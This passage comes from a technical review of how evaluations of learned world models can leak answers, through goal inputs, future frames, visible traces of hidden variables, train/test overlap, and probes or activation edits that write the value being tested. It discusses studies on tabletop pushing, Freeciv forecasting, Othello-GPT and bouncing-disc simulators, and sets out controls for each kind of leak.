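Two other results already made this score look suspicious. Adding duplicates of the shapes made the scene harder to read, but accuracy only fell from 0.92 with no duplicates to 0.91 with four. The relation taken from the network's estimates for the current image was right only 37% of the time, so the network apparently predicted the next moment far more accurately than it estimated the current one.

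Wang and colleagues then ran two controls. When they blanked out the goal and kept the images the same, average accuracy over three training runs fell to 0.27. They also replaced the goal with a false one that named a different relation. In 256 scenes, the predicted coordinates matched the false goal 94.5% of the time and the true scene 2.3% of the time.

A simple model of copying helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose the network copies the instruction in a fraction q of cases and otherwise reads the scene, with any errors spread evenly over the three wrong relations. If F is the share of predictions that follow the false goal and T is the share that follow the scene, then

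q = (3F + T − 1) / 2.

With F = 0.945 and T = 0.023, q is about 0.93. In the other 7% of cases, the network is correct about a third of the time, which is close to guessing. Both controls therefore indicate that almost none of the 0.90 came from the scene.

A test for leakage might not work, so the researchers also tried the false-goal test on a network they had built to leak. That network scored 0.97, while a network that never received a goal scored 0.03.

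The researchers repeated the test in two environments made by others. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the instruction specifies whether an object is on the agent's left or right, which is also what the researchers scored. The predictor's answer matched the instruction every time, whether the instruction was true or false. A model given only the scene reached 0.86, so the information was available there and fairly easy to use. In Language-Table, where a robot pushes blocks, an instruction such as "push the blue cube towards the red moon" names the objects but not the direction of movement, which depends on where they are. The score here measures how closely the predicted movement points in the direction implied by a false instruction, and it was about 0. It rose to 0.17 when the researchers added a direction word to the instruction.

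Wang and colleagues conclude that a model leaks when the instruction names the quantity being scored, however informative its other inputs are. A model might copy the goal only when its other inputs carry little information, so they weakened the action input in steps. On the synthetic task, the score was 0.975 with the full action and 0.986 with none, so the model copied even when the action was fully informative. The evidence from Language-Table is weaker. Objects there move about a tenth as far per step, and even the deliberate leak produced a score of only 0.17, so the original score of about 0 rules out a strong leak but not a slight one.

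### Removing the goal from the dynamics

The proposed fix removes the goal from the transition function, because what someone wants, unlike the action they take, has no effect on where a pushed block goes. In the corrected model, only the planner uses the goal, to score predicted outcomes. The researchers also trained this model directly on the objects' true coordinates in the current image, which they call supervised reading. The results with two duplicates, from one training run, show what each change contributed.

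| Model | Relation read from the current image | Predicted relation, goal given | Predicted relation, goal withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the dynamics | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Goal in the dynamics, supervised reading | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Goal-free dynamics, supervised reading | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A fourth model had neither the goal nor supervised reading, and its predictions were right about half the time, so both changes were necessary. The corrected model's accuracy averaged 0.88 over three training runs. Its predictor has no input for the goal, so its score is the same with and without the goal. The evidence for the fix is therefore its accuracy, not the match between the two columns.

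The fix did not improve control beyond the no-goal baseline. In the control test, a planner tried sequences of eight pushes inside the model, carried out the first push of the best sequence, then planned again. The corrected model achieved the goal in 29% of trials and the no-goal model in 30%. The leaky model achieved it in 14%, but in only 3%, about the same as random pushing, when the planner also gave it the goal during rollouts. A predictor that copies the goal forecasts success for every push, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

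With the true dynamics, the planner succeeded in 71% of trials, far more than with any of the learned models. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the predictor, which they trained on single steps. It underestimates how far objects move, and its errors build up over a rollout. Better perception can't correct those errors. The 0.88 is therefore evidence that the model represents where objects are, which is close to the encoding claim, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has learned what pushes do. Perception also generalized poorly, since a model trained on scenes with two duplicates fell to near chance with any other number, including none.

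These results all come from small models that the researchers trained themselves. They looked for a model with public weights that feeds language into its predictor and found none. The study therefore shows how such a leak works and how to detect it, but not how common it is in published systems.

### Four checks for a suspect input

Evaluators can use the same checks for any input that might contain the answer. They can withhold the input, replace it with a false one, score a predictor that sees nothing else, and confirm that the test detects a leak planted on purpose.

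| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the input | Accuracy stays the same | The model doesn't need the input, but it may still obey it when it is there |
| | Accuracy falls to chance | The model copies the input, or it can't work properly without it |
| Replace it with a false one | Predictions follow the false input | The input determines the answer |
| | Predictions follow the true state | The model gets the answer from somewhere else |
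| | Predictions follow neither | The replacement has disrupted the model, and the check is inconclusive |
| Score a predictor that sees only this input | It does well | High scores on this test are not evidence of learned dynamics |
| | It does no better than chance | The input alone doesn't give the answer, though it might in combination with others |
| Plant a leak | The test detects it | A clean result for the real model is informative |
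| | The test misses it | A clean result is uninformative |

Withholding or replacing an input tests the model, while the input-only predictor tests the benchmark. Wang and colleagues compare their finding to a problem in natural language inference, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that the second sentence alone often reveals the answer. A high score therefore can't show that a model uses the first sentence, though a particular model may still use it. On the tabletop, an input-only predictor needs no training, because reading the relation out of a true goal gives the right answer every time, and no model can score higher than this baseline.

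Evaluators can also give information away deliberately and use it as the baseline. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this when it asks language models to forecast events in the strategy game Freeciv. Most event questions state how often that kind of event occurs in the benchmark itself, which would normally count as leaked test data. But the score measures only the improvement over a forecast that repeats the stated rate, so copying the rate scores zero. One language model scored −0.034 without the rates, which is worse than repeating them, and 0.012 with them, which is slightly better.

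A planted leak should be about as large as the leaks the evaluator wants to rule out. Suppose a model copies a false instruction in 5% of cases. The chance that it never copies one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, in a test with 20 items, and below 1% in a test with 100. The 20-item test would easily detect a model built to copy every time but could still miss a model that copies 5% of the time.

### When withholding an input is unfair

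Accuracy can fall after an evaluator removes an input for several reasons, even if the input didn't give away the answer. The most obvious is that the task required the input. Without the sentence "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3", no model can determine that the apple moved, and even a program with the correct rules would fail. Evaluators can use such a program to decide what they may withhold. If its accuracy also falls, the removed text contained information the task requires.

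Mixed cases are harder, such as the tabletop goal, which names the two objects as well as the relation between them. Blanking out the goal also removes the description of which shapes matter, which could in principle explain the fall from 0.90 to 0.27. The false-goal test doesn't have this problem because it changes only the relation. The corrected model's accuracy of 0.88 also shows that a network can identify the right pair from the image alone.

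A model may also do badly without a goal because its training always included one. This makes the second model in the table of tabletop results hard to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.62 without the goal, although it read the current image correctly 86% of the time. Part of the fall may have come from having no goal to copy, and part from disruption by the unfamiliar blank. An evaluator who can retrain the model can separate the two by leaving the goal out of some or all training episodes and comparing the results. If retraining isn't possible, the false-goal test deserves more weight, because a false goal at least has a familiar form. Its falsehood is still new to the model if every goal in training was true, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why the model followed it 94.5% of the time.

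Finally, the check may accidentally change something else. Wang and colleagues first ran one version on newly generated scenes, whose images differed slightly from those in the training set. One model read relations with an accuracy of 0.84 on the training images but only 0.35 on the new ones. The second score alone would have suggested that the model couldn't perceive relations at all. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running these controls on images from the training distribution, which keeps them separate from the question of how well a model handles new images.

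### Observations from the future

Some models are designed to receive information about the frame they have to predict. Most video has no record of actions, so researchers train one network to compare two successive frames and summarise the difference as a short code, called a latent action. A second network then predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the first network receives the later frame as input, it can put a description of that frame in the code. If it does, the second network only has to decode the description, and a low prediction error doesn't show that it has learned the effects of actions.

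*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) tests whether the code copies content from the later frame by changing parts of that frame unrelated to the action, such as the background, before computing the code. The predictions then showed the altered background instead of the real one. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) joins the start of one video to the end of another, so that only a code containing the new frame could predict what follows the cut. Prediction error jumped at the cuts for every model in that study, and the researchers judged the remaining leakage to be minor. The two results are compatible because a code too small to hold a whole frame may still hold some of the background. A jump in error at a cut therefore rules out complete copying but not partial copying.

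*CLAW* (2026) measures leakage in this setting by applying the code from one video to the starting frames of others. A code that stands for an action should have a suitable effect in each new scene, while one that contains a picture will bring in parts of the old scene. The researchers calibrate the measure with two artificial models. One always predicts the true next frame and so has zero leakage, and the other deliberately leaks by using the entire future frame as its code.

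A large leak may raise a score only slightly. As a check on their Freeciv benchmark, Li and colleagues gave one language model a written account of what was going to happen. Its skill at forecasting quantities, measured relative to simply continuing the recent trend, rose only from 0.285 to 0.346. Removing all reports except the latest had a larger effect, lowering skill from 0.269 to 0.137. If the account had been included in the prompts by mistake, the higher score would probably not have looked unusual. The researchers therefore also use a program to search the prompts for hidden values and text from future turns, and it found no violations in 22,763 prompts.

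### Hidden variables that leave visible traces

In other tests, the model has to infer a hidden property of the environment from what happens. For some of the Freeciv questions, the model has to rank the computer-controlled civilizations by hidden traits such as aggression and expansion. The ordinary reports include each civilization's current plans, such as whether it is preparing for war. Li and colleagues leave these plans out of the trait questions because they can reveal the traits that the model is supposed to infer from behaviour.

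Sometimes the state itself contains the evidence, which is harder to remove than a field in a report. Benchmarks for robots and game-playing agents often randomise the dynamics between episodes by changing a mass, a force or the wind strength. This is meant to make a model work out the current setting from recent experience. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a benchmark may leave a model almost nothing to work out.

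Suppose the person who moves objects between the boxes is either careful and never drops anything, or clumsy and drops half of them outside, with equal odds. There are no "remove" instructions, so any object outside the boxes was dropped. At the start, the best prediction is that a move will fail with probability 0.25, and knowing whether the person is careful or clumsy would improve it. Once an object lies outside the boxes, the current state shows that the person is clumsy, so a model can give the right probability of 0.5 without remembering any earlier moves.

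Smirnov and colleagues measure what remains to be inferred with a quantity they call predictive headroom:

headroom = average of [ln T_θ(s'|s,a) − ln T̄(s'|s,a)].

Here θ is the hidden setting, and T_θ is the transition function for someone who knows it. T̄ is the best prediction from the current state and action alone, so it averages over the settings that could have led to that state. The difference is the reduction in log loss. Log loss is the penalty −ln p for having given probability p to what happened. The headroom is about 0.22 at the start of the boxes example and zero once an object lies outside.

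The researchers computed three versions of this quantity for three simulated environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each. In one environment, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. In another, the agent's actions fail with a hidden probability, and in the last, a hidden corner attracts a moving point.

| Environment | Fixed reference states, all settings equally likely | Visited states, all settings equally likely | Visited states, settings weighted by what the state reveals |
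|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind environment, the first drop occurs because the agent spends much of its time along the walls, where the wind can't push it any further. The larger drop, from 0.620 to 0.077, occurs because an agent in a particular corner was probably blown there, so one can infer the wind from its position. The failing actions have low headroom because the settings make little difference to what happens next, wherever the agent is.

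Moving the agent to a random position removes some of this evidence. Doing so every ten steps raised the headroom in the wind environment from 0.078 to 0.411, and doing so every two steps raised it to 0.723. With the attracting corner, resetting the position alone raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the point's velocity still showed which way it had been pulled. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they don't completely isolate the effect of the visible evidence.

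A model can legitimately use the agent's position to predict the effect of the wind, and its success still supports the claim that it predicts well. The narrower claim that it infers the dynamics from experience loses support, because a model without any memory could do as well. Similarly, if adding a component for inferring the setting barely improves predictions, the reason may be low headroom rather than a flaw in the component. The headroom measurements were made on single steps with random actions. An agent pursuing a goal would visit different states, so evaluators have to calculate the headroom for their own data.

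### Keeping construction data apart from test data

Overlap between training and test data is the most familiar kind of leakage, but what counts as overlap isn't always clear. The problem is pressing for language world models, which predict in text what a terminal, website or app will show after an agent's next command. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Trace2Env, which turns recordings of past sessions into a reference book about the environment. A language model consults this book when it predicts the response to a new command. If the recordings include the test sessions, the system can look up the answer.

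The researchers kept the reference book's sessions separate from the test in different ways, depending on what was available. For terminals and websites, they recorded new sessions and excluded those that strongly overlapped with the test. For Android apps and software engineering, they had only the benchmark's own sessions, so they used cross-fitting: they divided the sessions into five groups, kept all sessions for the same task in the same group, and tested each group with a reference book made from the other four. For ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, they dropped any recorded session that had the same type of goal, object and destination as a test task.

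Some overlap remained, and they reported its effect. The next table shows the improvement in points on a 100-point scale. The baseline is the same system without its reference book for terminals and websites, and a plain prompt for Android.

| Test cases | Number | Gain with GPT-5.6 Sol | Gain with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, task not in the recordings | 312 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Terminal, task in the recordings | 42 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
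| Web, no known link to a recorded task | 151 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Web, same task or template in the recordings | 49 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Android, app also in another group | 73 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| Android, app in no other group | 127 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

On the terminal, only 42 cases (12%) have a recorded task, but they account for about 39% of the overall gain with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 74% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gain on unseen tasks is too small to distinguish from zero. The website results show no such pattern, so overlap doesn't always help.

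The Android results show why the unit of separation matters. Keeping tasks separate still allowed the same app to appear in both the reference book and the test, and the gains were much larger when it did. Whether this is leakage depends on the claim. Other sessions with an app are legitimate training data if the claim is that the system has learned how that app behaves. But if the claim is that it can simulate new apps, only the last row of the table is relevant, and the result there with GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly negative.

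Separating the recordings also doesn't show what the underlying language model was trained on. Long and colleagues partly control for this by comparing versions that use the same language model, since anything it retained from training can help both. The difference between the two versions' scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score.

The problem arises on a larger scale in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which uses more than 10 million training trajectories. Each of its three training stages uses strictly separate data, and its test is built from new runs by five frontier models on nine established benchmarks. The paper calls this test entirely out of distribution, which is justified only if the tasks in the test are absent from the training trajectories. A new run on an established benchmark can still involve an old task with the same files and web pages, and keeping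 the training stages separate from one another doesn't prevent them from overlapping with the test.

Simulators make separation easier because they can generate new worlds. The Freeciv benchmark has 475 worlds, and the manual that Li and colleagues wrote for their expert reference system draws on 447 others. The two sets share the rules of the game, which a model of its dynamics is supposed to capture.

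## When probes and edits of internal states supply the answer

An evaluator's method can supply the answer even when the input does not reveal it. Researchers who claim that a network tracks the state of its environment usually train a probe to predict the state from the network's activations, or edit the activations and observe the effect. But the probe may work out the state itself from whatever information about the text the activations retain. An edit writes a value into the network, so finding that value there afterwards does not show that the network tracks the state.

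### How a probe can do the work itself

Training a probe in the boxes world takes four steps.

1. Run the trained network on several thousand texts without changing its weights.
2. Save its activations z at a fixed point, such as the last word of the last instruction.
3. Label each z with the apple's true location, which a short program works out from the text.
4. Fit a small predictor from z to the label on some of the texts, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

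The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score wᵢ·z + bᵢ for each of the four possible locations and picks the highest. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of its own before this step.

The problem starts with the labels, which give the probe the right answer for every training text. Suppose z holds only the words of the last instruction, "apple", "Box 1" and "Box 3", in that order. The probe can learn from the labels that the apple ends up in the second box named. It will then find the apple very reliably, even though the network itself doesn't contain that rule.

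A claim about dynamics needs an estimate of how much computation the network leaves to the probe. Measuring how much information z contains doesn't provide this. In the boxes world the text determines the state, so any network whose activations differ from text to text contains the full state in principle. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that activations can't contain more information about a property than the input does, and recommend using the most accurate probe available to estimate that information.

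### Controls for a probe

| Control | What the evaluator changes | Result that weakens the encoding claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The probe does about as well |
| Random labels | Arbitrary labels replace the true ones | The probe learns these about as well |
| Limited capacity | The probe gets fewer layers, units or examples | Accuracy collapses with a simpler probe |
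| Position | The probe reads a point where the answer can't yet be known, or sees only the position number | The probe still does well |
| Altered rules | The labels follow different dynamics | A refitted probe does about as well |

A network with random weights transforms its input but keeps much of the information in it, so a probe can often recover a good deal of that information. In the Alchemy test of Li, Nye and Andreas, the probe on an untrained network scored about 11 points lower than the probe on T5 for single beakers. Only that difference is evidence of what training added.

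Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the random-label control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorising which word had which. Their measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For the boxes, an evaluator could give each of the 48 instructions one of four random labels. Suppose a linear probe finds the apple in 88% of texts and predicts 45% of the random labels, while a large nonlinear probe scores 93% and 90%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 43 points for the linear probe and 3 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but it could have learned almost any rule that links the last instruction to an answer. When Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech,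 nonlinear probes were also much less selective than linear ones, and about as accurate.

Selectivity describes the probe more than the network, and the best limit on the probe's capacity isn't obvious in advance. A probe that is too simple can miss a state that the network represents in an unexpected form, so accuracy across a range of probe sizes is more informative than accuracy at one size.

Position controls catch a different error. In a network that reads from left to right, the activations at a word can't depend on later words. If a probe reads only the activations at the opening description and still predicts the result of a later instruction, it must be using regularities in the data, such as the watch usually ending up in Box 3. This control doesn't apply to BART and T5 as Li, Nye and Andreas used them, because their encoders read in both directions. A probe can also get part of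 the answer from the position number alone. After 50 moves in the board game Othello, 54 of the 64 squares hold a disc, whatever moves the players made.

The altered-rules control comes closest to testing whether a model captures dynamics. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. A probe could recover the robot's intermediate situations, which the training texts never stated. To test whether the probe itself was interpreting the programs, Jin and Rinard redefined the instructions, recomputed the situations, and trained new probes on the same activations. A probe that interprets the instructions should learn either set of meanings equally well. The new probes were clearly less accurate, so the activations specifically reflected the original meanings.

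The same control works for the box example, using texts in which the apple moves once and all six moves are equally common. Under the altered rule, the apple goes into the box that the instruction doesn't name, so "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3" puts it in Box 2. Only the labels change, not the texts or the network.

| What the activations hold | Probe for the real rule | Probe for the altered rule |
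|---|---|---|
| Only the apple's location after the move | 100% | 50% |
| Only the two box numbers, in order | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

If z encodes only that the apple is now in Box 3, the apple could have come from either Box 1 or Box 2. The altered rule would put it in the other of those two boxes, which the new probe can't reliably predict from z. If z encodes only the two box numbers, a linear probe can learn either rule by scoring the second number highest for the real rule and the missing number highest for the altered one. A gap in accuracy between the probes therefore supports the encoding claim, but the absence of a gap is inconclusive, because a network may have computed the location and also kept the box numbers.

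The choice of altered rule matters too. If the rule had sent the apple one box beyond its named destination, the altered location would be a fixed relabeling of the true one (1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 1). A probe on a network that holds only the true location would then score 100% on both rules, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the probe had computed the location itself.

### The case of Othello-GPT

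The best-known attempt to go beyond probes is the work on Othello-GPT by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only about 0.01% of the time.

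They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, so the nonlinear probe could have been computing the board itself, rather than reading it from the network's internal state.

To address this doubt with an edit, the researchers chose a position and a square whose disc they wanted to flip. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, step by step, until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated this at several later layers and let the network finish its prediction. If the network uses the board that the probe decodes, its predicted moves should be the legal moves on the altered board, which the probe was never trained on.

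Across 1,000 test cases, the edited network wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second result is more persuasive because the network can't have memorised what follows from a board that never occurs.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed much of the remaining doubt about the probe. Linear probes are highly accurate if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black and white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and no linear function can combine these two facts in the required way. The earlier linear probes had therefore been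 trained to predict the wrong quantity. Adding a vector along the new directions changed the predicted moves about as effectively as the original editing procedure had.

The main dispute since then is over how the network computes its board representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many neurons respond to conditions on a small part of the board, such as a particular square having just been played while its neighbours hold certain discs. It suggests that the board representation is the sum of many such local rules rather than the product of one compact procedure, but doesn't rule out that the network also has such a procedure.

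Supporters of the original claim can answer that this describes how the network tracks the board and is not evidence that it fails to. Othello's rules are local, since a disc changes colour only because of what lies along a line through it, so a large enough set of local rules could be correct everywhere. The difference would show on rare positions that no rule covers, so testing such positions would do more to settle the dispute than better probes would.

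Evidence from 2025 is mixed. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features. Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained Othello networks further to output whole boards. The networks' incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones, so a network may keep only the distinctions that its training task rewards. *Case Study*, an unsigned critique of the Othello claim, accepts that the board can be decoded but calls the label "world model" a case of "interpretive inflation". It recommends testing weaker and stronger versions of the edit and checking for side effects.

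The edits show that the network uses a representation of the board to decide which moves are legal. People often conclude more than this, but legality depends on the present board, while the transition function in Othello determines which discs flip after a move. The test ends before the network has to apply that function to the edited board.

### What an edit has to change by itself

A little algebra shows why reading back a written value is worthless as evidence. Suppose a linear probe gives "the apple is in Box 3" the score w·z. An evaluator edits the activations by adding αw, and the score becomes

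w·(z + αw) = w·z + α‖w‖².

If α is large enough, the probe will output Box 3 for any network, even one with random weights. The same is true of any output that is little more than a readout of the edited activations.

Evidence has to come from consequences that the edit didn't specify and from facts that it should have left unchanged. Suppose the apple is in Box 1 and the key and coin are in Box 2, and an evaluator edits the network's activations to represent the apple as being in Box 3. The text then continues, and the evaluator compares the network's answers with those of a program that starts from the edited state.

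| What the evaluator checks | Correct answer after the edit | Correct answer without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the apple? | Box 3 | Box 1 |
| Where is it after "Move the apple from Box 3 to Box 2"? | Box 2 | Box 1, because the instruction doesn't fit |
| Where is it after "Remove the apple from Box 1"? | Box 3, because the instruction doesn't fit | Outside |
| Where are the key and the coin? | Box 2 | Box 2 |

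The first row is the value that was written. The next two rows require the network to apply a rule to that value, and the last detects an edit that disturbs everything. In *How reliable are causal probing interventions?*, Canby and colleagues (2025) likewise require a probing edit to fully change its target and leave other properties alone.

Failure on the middle rows isn't always strong evidence against a language model, because the words "The apple is in Box 1" are still in its input and the model can use them again. If it collects information about a box only when that box is queried, as Tang and colleagues' probes suggested, an edit at an earlier word may have no effect. The test is easier to interpret for models that carry all their information from one step to the next in a single state.

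### Separating the written value from its consequences

Liu and Chen (2026) apply this separation to such a model in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their environment is a simulated square arena with two discs that bounce off the walls and each other. The network has a hidden state of 192 numbers. It receives the discs' positions and velocities for the first five steps and again at step 7, then must predict the next 12 steps without further observations.

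The edit changes one velocity component of one disc at step 7. Liu and Chen construct it as follows.

1. They run the network twice on the same history. In the second run, the observation at step 7 shows the changed velocity.
2. They subtract one hidden state from the other, and repeat this for 1,024 pairs.
3. They find the few directions that best capture these differences. Such a set of directions is what they call a low-rank carrier.
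4. They fit a linear formula that takes the discs' present state and the requested change and gives the distance to move along each direction.
5. In a new test case, they add the resulting vector to the hidden state once and let the network run.

The formula isn't given the hidden state that the changed observation would have produced, so it can't copy the answer from there. Before interpreting any edit, the researchers check that the network predicts the changed future correctly when it observes the changed velocity in the ordinary way. If the network fails this check, it has no correct prediction for an edit to reproduce. In three newly trained networks, at least 92% of cases in every group passed.

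The scoring keeps five things apart. A case counts as a success only if it is within the limit on all of them.

| What is scored | Comparison with the simulator | Can the edit pass by writing alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The edited value | The changed velocity component, at step 7 | Yes |
| Derived quantities | 13 quantities such as relative velocity and distance, at step 7 | Largely, since they follow from the state by arithmetic |
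| The future | All positions and velocities over the next 12 steps | No |
| Unaffected coordinates | The largest error among the other seven, at step 7 | No, a clumsy edit disturbs them |
| Physical consistency | Whether each step follows from the last without overlaps or jumps | No |

Liu and Chen scored trajectories without collisions separately from those with collisions involving discs or walls. A network passed if at least 80% of its cases succeeded in each group and it met several other conditions. Of the carriers they tried, the smallest that worked had four directions. They then froze the method and tested it on the three new networks.

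| New network | Success without collisions | Success with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100% | 92.2% |
| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three passed both groups, which met the rule the researchers had set in advance. Random changes of equal size never passed, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment didn't produce the intended result either. One extension changed both velocity components of a disc at once. About 90% of cases succeeded, even though the network had never trained on such changes and the formula had never been fitted to them.

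The limits on error are generous compared with the edits, which were of three sizes: 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264. Liu and Chen divide each error by the typical spread of the quantity, which is about 0.4 for a velocity component, and the limit for the edited value is 0.39 where there are no collisions. If an edit of 0.132 has no effect, the error is 0.132/0.4 = 0.33, which passes. By the same arithmetic, an unedited rollout is within every limit for the two smaller sizes, before counting the network's own errors. If the three sizes were equally common, doing nothing would succeed in about two thirds of the cases without collisions. That is below the required 80%, and the no-edit control behaved as it should. But on that assumption, the third network's 71.1% is hardly better than making no edit. Results for each size of change, or a skill score against the unedited rollout, would be more informative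 than a pass rate.

The same weakness probably explains the study's negative result. When the researchers edited positions instead of velocities, all three networks passed the prediction test with the intended edit, with a random edit and with no edit. The largest shift was 0.20, and positions have a spread of at least 0.56, so ignoring the shift gives an error of at most 0.36. If the limits were the same as before, no network could have failed the test. None of the three passed the stricter test of whether the intended edit did better than one aimed at the wrong disc. The controls were meant to catch such cases, and Liu and Chen accordingly make no claim about positions.

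Editing the network's state along four directions is enough to change its later predictions. After one step, less than 3% of the edit's effect (measured by squared size) remains in those directions, and the rest has spread through the other 188 dimensions. This spread supports the result because it means the network's own updates produced the later predictions. The scope is still narrow, because half of the training trajectories contained a sudden velocity change of the kind tested, and the study involved no actions. The results support the claim that these networks use velocity to predict motion, but don't show whether they would predict the effects of actions.

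### How long an edit lasts

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of an edit's benefit remains after the editing stops, in larger models that predict images. It tests each of three such models on Crafter (a survival game on a grid), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and CoinRun (a platform game). DIAMOND generates each new frame from the last four, DreamerV3 carries a recurrent memory from step to step, and STORM applies a transformer to a compressed history.

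They edit one prediction and then leave the model to make eight more. A second rollout has the same actions and the same random noise but no edit. If q(h) is the quality of the prediction h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, the gain is

gain(h) = q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h).

The immediate gain is gain(0), and the sustained gain is the average of gain(1) to gain(8).

Their reference edit replaces the model's own activations with those it computes from real observations. This deliberately leaks the correct information, so the immediate gain only shows that this information has an effect. The sustained gain is more informative because the model isn't given the later frames. The table gives the immediate gain followed by the sustained gain. Each task has its own measure of quality, so the columns aren't comparable.

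| Model | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.2, then 10.8 | 6.0, then 9.0 | 7.6, then 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7, then 1.2 | 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| STORM | 8.3, then 3.6 | 12.1, then 8.9 | 6.2, then 3.4 |

The reference edit still helped over the later steps in all nine combinations. As the researchers extended the window from one later step to eight, the average gain shrank in five combinations and grew in the other four. The paper opens with a more dramatic example from CoinRun, where terrain accuracy rises from 72.2% to 96.4% and falls back to 70.0% eight steps later, compared with 61.3% without the edit. Yao and colleagues chose that event because it shows a repair followed by a decline, so the averages are a better guide to the edit's typical effect.

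Part of a sustained gain may not depend on the present state. In DreamerV3 on Crafter, taking the reference activations from eight steps earlier turned the immediate gain into a loss of 0.5, as one would expect from outdated information, but the sustained gain was still 0.4, about a third of its usual value.

In practice, an edit can't use the real observation, so the researchers also fitted ten editing methods to training data. Sustained gains from one of these, an adaptation of the low-rank carrier, ranged from −0.1 to 1.1 and were close to zero for most combinations. Across all ten methods, 68 of 90 results were worse on the test data than on the data used to choose the settings, and 25 went from beneficial to harmful. The training sets had only 15 to 36 events per task, so the failures are stronger evidence of how hard it is to fit an edit than of what the models represent.

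In the most revealing control, the researchers requested no change by giving the editors a target image identical to the one the model had already predicted. An edit that depends on the request should then do nothing useful.

| Model and task | Editing method | Sustained gain, real request | Sustained gain, no change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM, Crafter | Inverting a probe | 2.06 | 0.31 |
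| DIAMOND, CoinRun | Combining probe directions | 2.25 | −1.11 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | Low-rank carrier | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | LoReFT | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | Delayed LoReFT | 3.24 | 3.24 |

LoReFT learns a few directions and a rule for shifting the activations along them. On Cartpole with DreamerV3, it was the best of the ten methods and beat the reference edit, which no fitted method did in any other test. But it produced the same gain whatever change was requested. It seems to correct an error that the model makes routinely. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the edit set a particular fact about the cart or the pole. The same applies to the clearest success of Delayed LoReFT, a version that Yao and colleagues trained on the four frames after the edit to make its effects last.

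They also traced how the effects persist. One step after the edit, they restored one part of the model's state to its unedited version and measured how much of the gain remained over steps 9 to 24. For DIAMOND on Crafter, the reference edit's gain of 5.4 vanished when they restored the newest frame and was unchanged when they restored the three older ones. In DreamerV3 the effect persists through the recurrent memory, and in STORM through both the latest prediction and the stored history. DIAMOND's edit therefore persists only because it changed a frame that the model then took as input. An evaluator who edited that frame directly would learn as much about the dynamics, with fewer assumptions about what the activations mean.

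A lasting gain is also measured relative to the unedited rollout, which may be poor. On the CoinRun development levels, DIAMOND's ordinary predictions were worse on average than the no-change baseline, which keeps the last real frame. Unlike Liu and Chen's scores, these scores don't separate the edited property from properties that should have stayed the same, because they measure how well the prediction matches reality.

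### When the mapping is too flexible

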